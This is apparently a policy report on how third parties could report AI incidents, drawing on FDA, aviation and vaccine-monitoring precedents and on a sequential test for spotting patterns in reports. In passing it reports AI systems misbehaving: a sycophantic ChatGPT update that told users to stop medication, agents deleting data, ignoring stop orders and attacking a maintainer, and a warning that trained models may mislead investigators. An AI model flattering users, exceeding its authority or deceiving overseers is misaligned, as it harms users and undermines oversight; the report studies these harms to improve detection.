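Software can filter the reports before staff read them. Suppose a filter flags 5% of the 12,000 reports and catches 80% of the serious ones. Staff would read 600 reports and find nine or ten serious ones, about one in 63, and two people could do the work. But two or three serious reports a week would be among the 11,400 that nobody reads. These would tend to be the ones least like the earlier incidents used to train the filter.

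Some harms would hardly appear in these reports, since someone who is losing touch with reality, for example, is unlikely to file one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people at the time, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the share has stayed the same, 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 such people, 70 times the number of reports of every kind in the middle row.

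### What many small reports can show

A single complaint that a chatbot encouraged a strange belief describes one bad conversation. Somebody has to count the complaints to find that 300 people made the same one in a month, which would suggest a fault in the model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American systems that collect reports from the public.

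The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. This helps individual customers, but according to the paper, no enforcement action or law is known to have come from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found such patterns in the data. By contrast, officials who use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several that way.

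AI has no widely used public system for counting incident reports, so complaints on social media sometimes serve that purpose. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it told some of them to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault was easy to demonstrate, often funny, and affected nearly everyone. Meanwhile, Reddit users described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation, but no comparable fix followed. The paper suggests that Reddit's long individual stories made a pattern harder to see, though it accepts that the delusions were also a harder problem than one bad update.

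Even unsystematic posts can give early warning. A later analysis that the paper cites found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on a ChatGPT forum grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have seen the change almost as it happened, but could not have told from the posts how common such use was or whether the new model had caused it.

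### A test that runs with every report

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a statistical method for deciding when a pattern in the reports is real. It looks for groups of people whom a system harms more than others, and works in four steps:

1. List the groups, which may overlap, and work out each group's share of everyone who used the system. This is the baseline.
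2. Choose how over-represented a group must be among the reports before it matters, for example twice its baseline.
3. Each time a report arrives, update a score for every group.
4. Flag a group when its score crosses a set threshold, and carry on with the others.

Checking after every report makes this fast, but it also makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the data is checked once. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm, and someone who keeps checking will eventually get one.

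One version of the method avoids this by treating the score as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The method was written for groups of people, but the arithmetic also works for products. Suppose 5% of online shops that use coding agents use the pharmacy's agent, and the investigators want to know whether it accounts for more than 10% of reports of deleted data. The gambler starts with €1. Each report about that agent multiplies the money by 1.9, and each report about another agent multiplies it by 0.9. If the agent's true share of reports is 10%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. If its share is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

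In a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever turning €1 into €290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the gambler plays. If investigators watch 29 products and flag one only when its gambler reaches €290, the chance of ever flagging any product wrongly is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. In general, with a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the number of groups divided by α. (The real method adjusts the size of the bets as it learns.)

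If the pharmacy's agent accounted for 30% of the reports, the gambler would reach €290 after about 48 reports, roughly 14 of them about that agent. That would take almost six months at two reports a week, but less than three weeks at 20 a week, a rate an authority might reach by pooling reports from several countries.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With a factor of two and a 10% false-alarm limit, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A quicker version, whose guarantee is only approximate, flagged the men after 34 reports, on 22 February. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

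That is a good result, but the test was easier because it looked only at myocarditis, which doctors had already begun to suspect from individual cases. Someone running it on AI incidents would have to choose which harm to count before knowing which one mattered.

The second, harder trial used simulated reports because nobody had collected real ones from people whom lenders had turned down. The researchers based the simulation on 2019 records from three large American mortgage lenders and searched 115 groups for any that lenders refused unusually often despite healthy finances. When financially healthier applicants were more likely to report, the betting version needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group at a factor of 1.2, and the first group it flagged had, on average, 1.7 times the normal risk. At a factor of 1.8 it needed more than 16,000 reports, and in one of 100 runs it had still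 not flagged any group after 40,000.

The false-alarm guarantee covers over-representation among the reports, which may not reflect greater harm because some groups complain more readily. If a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of reports but may report up to 25% more readily than average, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. Anyone using this formula has to guess the 25%. In one mortgage simulation, where people with weaker finances reported most, the quickest version flagged groups whose real risk was only 5% above average.

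Because the method compares groups, it would also miss a harm that affected everyone equally, as the flattering ChatGPT update nearly did. When two groups are harmed to the same degree, it tends to detect the harm to the larger one first.

For AI incidents, the baseline would be the hardest part to establish. Developers know how many people use a model and for what, but a regulator would have to ask them, and nobody knows this for downloaded models. Reports would also have to name the product, which the pharmacy could do but the garden centre's owner could not.

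### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Adding up related incidents is also one of eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor goes through these questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without harm.
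4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems share?

They applied the criteria to ten incidents, with these results:

| Result | Incidents |
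|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; deliberate contamination of AI training data |
| Alert, a lower level (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

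The team tested its own framework on paper rather than on live reports, using public and mostly well-documented cases that it chose itself. The exercise therefore shows what an assessor might decide once the facts are known, but not how well the criteria would work on the moderator's complaint about spam. The team acknowledges that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

The paper's own results support that caution. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were supposedly escalated because each case's harms, taken together, reached the fourth of five severity levels. But the paper also finds that neither case reached that level in any single category by the scale's descriptions. Each scored three in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining scores. The assessors seem to have escalated these cases because they were plainly serious, which was sensible but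 not based on the criteria.

The school shooting case is more relevant to the delay. Under the framework's rules it is discarded, because the test is whether AI caused the harm and here the AI system was at most a source of warning. But the company allegedly saw danger and told nobody, and the people running an escalation system should learn from that kind of failure. The framework also asks about attribution first, so a victim who could not show that AI was involved might never reach the question about patterns.

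Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules, including the AI Act and SB 53, that hide harms:

- They wait for confirmed harm even where the danger comes earlier. A developer may see a model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next.
- They assess incidents one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and each might look moderate alone.
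- Their thresholds are hard to apply. A company's logs don't show whether it has infringed a fundamental right, and SB 53's casualty threshold excludes much that is serious.
- They look for events with a beginning and an end. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may have neither.

Banking rules partly address the second problem, because DORA requires a financial firm to add up incidents with the same root cause. But each firm adds up only its own incidents, so this would not help with the 30 banks that bought the same faulty agent.

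For ongoing harms, the paper applies another idea from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could likewise respond to a change in the rate of a harm instead of to each case. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of a mental health crisis, a rise to 0.1% after a model update would be reportable. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, that increase would mean 360,000 more people a week.

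This would catch a harm that affects all users equally, which a comparison between groups cannot. It requires companies to agree on what to count, count it continuously and accept a limit on the rate. They now publish occasional studies with different definitions. OpenAI counts signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could seriously undermine a person's independence. Anthropic found these in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A regulator that had set a limit for that rate might have asked about the rise while it was happening.

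## Designing a channel that third parties will use

A regulator can respond to a rising rate of harm only if somebody reports the harm. To get reports from pharmacies, wiki moderators and cloud hosts, a legislator has to decide who may report, who must, and whether events without harm count. The legislator also has to decide who receives the reports, how the law protects people who send them, and what the recipient owes those people. Hospitals, doctors and pilots have worked for decades under reporting rules that answer these questions in different ways.

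Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and pesticides, and sorted their design choices into seven dimensions. California's public channel under SB 53 fits these dimensions roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Options | California's public channel |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Mostly learning, since Cal OES has few powers over companies |
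| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, other third parties, companies, their employees, governments | Anyone, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss, or harm | Harm, except when a model deceives its developer |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
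| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Possible sharing, and a yearly summary |

Whether the channel is meant for learning from incidents or for penalizing companies affects most of the other choices. A company that made a mistake won't readily describe it to an agency that can fine it. Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both goals, and they suggest running separate ones. The conflict is milder for many outsiders. The wiki's moderator did nothing wrong and has no reason to mind if a report leads to a fine for OpenAI. The pharmacy has more reason to hesitate, because it let the agent reach the backups.

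### Who may report and who must

The evidence for letting everyone report is fairly good. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also filed. Information about AI incidents is probably more scattered than information about bird strikes, which leave physical evidence.

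Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires a state office to set up a reporting mechanism for developers and members of the public, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI. The form will ask for the same four items as California's.

Requiring outsiders to report is harder to justify. The closest precedent is American hospitals. *Medical Devices* (1986), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, surveyed a representative sample of community hospitals about ten devices. Of the problems the hospitals noticed in 1984, 99% never reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals reported 51% of the problems to somebody outside the hospital, usually the maker or a distributor, and 83% of those reports were oral.

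Medical device makers had to report to the FDA from December 1984. GAO's 1989 follow-up, *Medical Devices*, found that the FDA had been receiving about 2,500 reports a year and received about 18,000 a year over the next three years. Congress then extended the duty to hospitals and nursing homes from late 1991. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the rule for them. They must tell both the FDA and the maker about a death that a device may have caused. They report a serious injury only to the maker, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They have ten working days to make these reports. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary.

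GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) examined what followed.

| | Before the hospital duty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital problems reaching the FDA | About 1% for ten devices, 1984 | No comparable figure |
| Reports from hospitals and similar facilities | Rare | About 3,200 a year, 1992–95 |
| Reports from makers | About 19,000 a year, 1987–90 | About 70,600 a year, 1991–94 |

The Congressional Budget Office had expected that requiring hospitals to report would bring in 40,000 more reports a year. Between 1992 and 1995, facilities reported 978 deaths, while manufacturers reported 5,976. Manufacturers had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed their device was not to blame, which explains part of the gap. But the FDA also saw "gross underreporting or misunderstanding" by the facilities.

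The rise in makers' reports is more encouraging, but it doesn't show whether hospitals' duty to report worked well or hardly at all. Hospitals may have contributed to the rise, since the law sends most of their reports to makers first, but the FDA did not ask makers where their information came from. Complaints about breast implants also accounted for nearly a third of makers' reports in 1992–94.

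Many hospitals didn't know about the duty. In a 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew about it, although the FDA had mailed its draft rule to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals. The final rule took effect in July 1996, more than four years after the duty began. The European Commission's guidance on AI incidents is also still a draft, with a year left before the first deployers must report.

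An AI duty would be harder to comply with than the hospital duty in most respects. A nurse who sees a pump fail knows what the device is, and its maker's name is on it. The pharmacy may know only the brand on its agent, and the garden centre's owner never saw the agent that changed her prices. The FDA could write to every hospital, but nobody has a list of businesses that use AI agents. Reporting would be easier in one respect, because software can fill in the time, the product and the request identifier automatically.

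Judging by how drug side effects are reported, voluntary reporting alone would probably miss many incidents. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked intensively for side effects in a group of patients and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

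A low reporting rate is less damaging when a fault is common. If each victim independently has a 6% chance of reporting, 50 incidents give a 95% chance of at least one report, 20 give 71%, and five give 27%. A voluntary channel would therefore probably reveal an agent that deletes data at hundreds of shops, but it would be unreliable for detecting a fault that kills someone at each of five hospitals.

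Third parties may report AI incidents even less reliably than doctors report side effects, because doctors know which drug they prescribed and many learned about side effects in their training. Opening a channel to the public also changes the kind of reports it receives. After changes to EU drug law took effect in 2012, reports to the European database rose, mainly because patients and other non-professionals sent in non-serious ones, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*.

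In an October 2026 memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang call for reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Their argument is strongest for open-weight models, since the developer cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy. They would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used in training. The pharmacy's coding agent would then be covered, whatever model it ran on.

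A reporting duty on everyone who runs an AI agent would be too broad. By early 2026, people had published and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. The duty would cover a student's calendar assistant, and a criminal with a downloaded model would not report anyway. For open models, the realistic reporters are victims and the companies that rent out servers.

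### Events that did no harm

Wei and Heim found that near-miss reports usually go through the same system as reports of harm and are usually voluntary. They also found agreement in the literature they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting a near miss.

The FDA's experience shows that an agency can receive more reports than it can process promptly. Between March 1994 and April 1995 it accumulated a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports because it entered reports of deaths and serious injuries first. Many of the malfunction reports were not available for full review until 1996. The FDA said it had screened them for urgent hazards and that public health had not suffered. But malfunction reports are meant to help prevent deaths, and they are of little use for that if they are reviewed two years later.

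Proposals from GovAI and from Arnold and Llerena would widen what developers must report. GovAI would require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would have covered what OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki, without anyone having to establish whether it caused harm. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Officials could adjust the list as they learned which events mattered.

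The third comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Ortega (2025), *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security*, proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no threat to national security, with evidence for each claim. An incident is any event that weakens one of the claims. If a developer had claimed that its system could not help an amateur break into a power company, and an amateur used it to get halfway in, the developer would have to report this within 24 hours, even if the power supply was not interrupted.

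A developer would find Ortega's definition unusually clear, and it includes near misses without a separate rule. It is much less useful to the power company, which probably could not read a document full of sensitive security claims. The paper also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in only through the model already on sale. Ortega accepts in a footnote that consumers and downstream developers may need their own way to report.

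All three definitions depend on a judgement that the developer is best placed to make. The wiki's moderator, for instance, did not find the spam unexpected. A trigger for outsiders should describe what they can see, such as an automated system doing something nobody in the organisation had authorised, or continuing after someone told it to stop. A report could then be valid even if the cause turned out to be an ordinary bug.

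Exceptions to reporting rules also need careful drafting. Some US states once excused companies from reporting stolen data if the data was encrypted, and companies used the exception even when the thief had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. An AI law that excused companies from reporting incidents "during testing" could be just as easy to exploit.

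### Who receives the report

American companies already face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. An outsider reporting an AI incident should not have to choose among that many. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a simpler model. People call a single number to report environmental damage, railway accidents or suspicious activity at sea, and the center passes each report to the agency responsible.

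An AI desk would have a harder job. A derailed train is in a known place and belongs to a known railway, so the centre can route the call at once. The garden centre's report would arrive without a developer's name, and somebody would have to identify the developer before the desk could work out who should act. The desk would need technical staff and a contact at every large developer and host.

Either a regulator or a body without powers to punish could run the channel. Wei and Heim found evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can take enforcement action. But a regulator may not want to invite reports that make its own work look bad. A body without powers to punish wins trust more easily but depends on others to act. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting,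 with a separate agency to investigate significant incidents.

Arnold and Llerena propose passing information to whoever can use it. Serious threats to national security would go to the federal government, and news of a software flaw would go to the companies that might be exposed to it. For outsiders, this forwarding matters more than who receives the report first, because a report to a weak agency can still be useful if the agency must send it on. Cal OES may forward reports but is not required to.

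GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the voluntary inquiries into the 2026 incidents taught useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents but has no regulatory power. Companies cooperate partly because participants get access to what the board learns.

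An AI investigator would need stronger rights of access, because a model leaves no wreckage in a public field. Ortega would let the agency test the system extensively, see some of its inner workings and demand documents. Even that might not be enough. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a common way of training models by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. An outsider's server log is valuable here because it does not depend on the model's account of itself, or on the developer's. (An agent with full control of the server could have altered the log, so investigators would want the network company's records as well.)

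### Protecting the person who reports

The best-known protection for reporters is in aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which funds it. According to the FAA, pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report any situation they think compromised safety, whether they were involved or only saw it. A NASA analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter, and an FAA circular prohibits using the reports for enforcement.

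Reporters also get limited relief from penalties if the FAA learns of a violation another way. The conditions NASA lists include that the violation was not deliberate, that the reporter had committed no others in the past five years, and that the report arrived within ten days. Some reports are not protected, and NASA forwards those with the reporter's name attached.

The system has received over 2.3 million reports and now receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*. NASA has sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. These figures do not measure how many incidents pilots leave unreported.

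Copying the system has proved difficult. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that a scheme for AI would do better, since developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details and have almost no unions to help run it.

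Outsiders face two further problems. First, a pilot who reports a mistake fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear because it issues the licences. The pharmacy fears a data protection fine, a patient's lawsuit and bad publicity, and no single agency controls all three. Second, NASA can remove names from a report and still have a useful account of how two aircraft came too close. If an AI desk removed the shop's web address, the exact times and the strange text the agent wrote, nobody could trace the agent. The desk would have to keep a complete copy for tracing and publish only a stripped one.

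GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for those who report candidly and early. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in reporting, and would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Both proposals are mainly about developers. Deployers probably need protection at least as much, because they have fewer lawyers and most current rules don't require them to report.

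A safe harbour that is too generous would let a company avoid compensating a victim by reporting the incident. Protecting the report instead of the conduct avoids this. For example, if a pharmacy reported an incident that harmed a patient, the patient's lawyer could not use the report in court, but could still demand the database logs and question the engineer. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected in this way. Survey answers are only moderate evidence of what people would do, and a company's lawyers may be more cautious than a doctor.

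Individuals such as the moderator should be able to stay anonymous. Staff cannot ask an anonymous reporter for the missing log file, however, unless the form issues a code that lets the person return and read questions.

### What the recipient must do in return

Hospitals and manufacturers told GAO in the 1990s that they did not know how the FDA used their reports. The FDA did not routinely tell hospitals what its analyses found, or record how long it took to act on a serious problem. It is hard to measure how many reports this discouraged, but a nurse who hears nothing back after one report has little reason to file another.

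A useful promise would cover an acknowledgement, a decision by a fixed date, and a final message saying what happened. GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix a failure, and would have someone check that they had done so and share the lessons with other companies. The reporter should hear about the fix too, because the pharmacy needs to know whether it can switch the agent back on.

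Arnold and Llerena suggest asking only for a simple notice at first if a full report would interfere with stopping the damage. The details can follow when the incident is over or when officials ask. This suits outsiders, who have few details to give on the first day.

Keeping these promises costs money. The FDA spent about $8 million and used about 80 full-time staff on its device reports in 1996, having received about 100,000 reports the year before, which is roughly $80 and an hour and a half of work per report. The earlier calculation for a large chatbot service allowed five minutes to read each report. At the FDA's rate, the same 12,000 reports a week would need about 500 people instead of 25 and cost $50 million a year in 1996 dollars. Software would reduce these numbers, but reading is clearly a small part of the work.

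### The case against a duty on deployers and hosts

The argument for requiring third parties to report is that voluntary systems miss most events and developers do not always report, even when they have a duty to. Herbosch notes that OpenAI did not report to the EU a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty over what EU law covers may be part of the reason.

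A fair objection to a reporting duty is that it would produce many false alarms. The law did not require at least 57% of the reports that hospitals and similar facilities sent to the FDA in 1992–95. A frightened business will report every odd result from a chatbot, and those reports will delay the important ones. A narrow trigger and examples on the form would help. Some of the extra reports would also be useful. About half of the unrequired reports to the FDA described malfunctions, which the agency wanted to hear about but could not require facilities to report.

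The objection that reports will be duplicated is weaker. If the pharmacy, the software company and the host all report the same deletion, each has a different part of the evidence, just as air traffic staff added details to reports of bird strikes that others had already filed. Duplicate forms are a burden, however, since a European pharmacy may already have two to fill in. The easiest remedy is to add the question "Was an AI system involved?" to those forms and have the recipient copy the report to the AI desk.

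For small firms, the main expense would be finding out whether they have to report. Suppose 200,000 of them use AI agents, one in 200 has a reportable incident each year, and a report costs €1,500. The reports would cost €1.5 million. But if every firm spent two hours at €50 an hour checking whether the duty applied, that would cost €20 million, mostly for firms with nothing to report. Exempting firms with fewer than 50 employees, as EU cybersecurity law mostly does, would avoid nearly all of this expense. Exempt firms could still report voluntarily.

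A first report can omit the customer's prompts and give the time, the model, the kind of damage and an account number that only the host can match to a customer. Officials could then ask the customer for the content or get a court order. Confidentiality is the hosts' best argument against reporting, because some customers would leave a host that might send their prompts to the government. But AWS customers have already accepted one exception to confidentiality, since AWS reserves the right to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

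A host that doesn't monitor its traffic has nothing to report, so a duty based on what a host knows would reward the companies that review the least. It might put AWS at a disadvantage for having staff who read flagged prompts. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger for developers, who will do fewer or worse risk assessments if an assessment triggers a reporting duty and the law sets no minimum for assessments. The law would therefore have to require some minimum of monitoring, at least for the strongest models, which the big hosts already monitor.

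Liability affects both groups. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear that incident reports will reach a court. A duty to report without protection could therefore leave less evidence than a voluntary system would. This risk seems manageable if reports are protected and a separate rule requires firms to keep logs.

On balance, the objections rule out a general reporting duty for everyone who uses AI. They are much less convincing against a narrow duty for hosts and larger deployers that covers only grave events and requires only a short notice. Even the narrow duty would need a final rule and proper publicity before it began, or it would probably fail as the hospitals' reporting duty did.

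### One workable intake process

The process below combines the better-supported choices. The time limits are proposals, and no existing law contains the whole scheme.

| Step | Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | One desk accepts reports from anyone. The form asks what happened, when, and what evidence exists. It does not ask for a legal category or the model's name | Evidence from bird strikes for open access; the Coast Guard's centre as a working example of a single desk; judgement for the wording |
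| 2. Duty | Hosts, and deployers with 50 or more employees, send a short notice within 72 hours of having reason to suspect that an AI system contributed to a death, a serious injury or major damage, or ignored an order to stop | Mixed evidence from hospitals; judgement for the size and the deadline |
| 3. First reading | The reporter gets a reference number at once, and a person reads the report within two working days | Judgement |
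| 4. Search | The desk sends the times, network addresses and any distinctive text to large developers and hosts, which must search their records and answer within three working days | Judgement, encouraged by how OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence |
| 5. Handover | The desk must pass a credible report to an agency that can act, and warn others at risk | Aviation's alerts, which show that this is feasible but not how much harm it prevents |
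| 6. Protection | Nobody may use a prompt, honest report against the person or company that sent it; the underlying facts stay open to courts and regulators | Heavy use of the aviation system and one survey of doctors; the railways are evidence against expecting too much |
| 7. Investigation | An independent body examines deaths and faults that several developers share | The air accident model; judgement for the threshold |
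| 8. Reply | The reporter learns the outcome, and the desk publishes how many reports it received, read and passed on | Hospitals' complaints about the FDA; nobody has measured the effect on reporting |

The garden centre is too small to have a duty to report, but its owner could use the form. If she reported the changed prices on Monday, a member of the desk's staff would read the report by Wednesday and send the times and the phrase TEMP_OLIVE_CHECK_7 to the developers and hosts. They would answer by the following Monday, eight days after the break-in. Even if she first spent two weeks suspecting a former employee, the answers would arrive on day 22, before the 30-day logs expired. If nobody found a match, the desk would keep the phrase in case another shop reported it.

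She needs the compulsory searches most, but they have the least evidence behind them. Developers might search carelessly, and criminals or competitors might send in false phrases to find out what other people's agents had been doing. To prevent this misuse, the desk would tell the reporter only that it had found the responsible company, and would pass the details to the agency handling the case. The government could test the searches before making them law by staging 50 harmless break-ins on its own websites, using agents from several developers through several hosts, and counting how many the companies found within three days.
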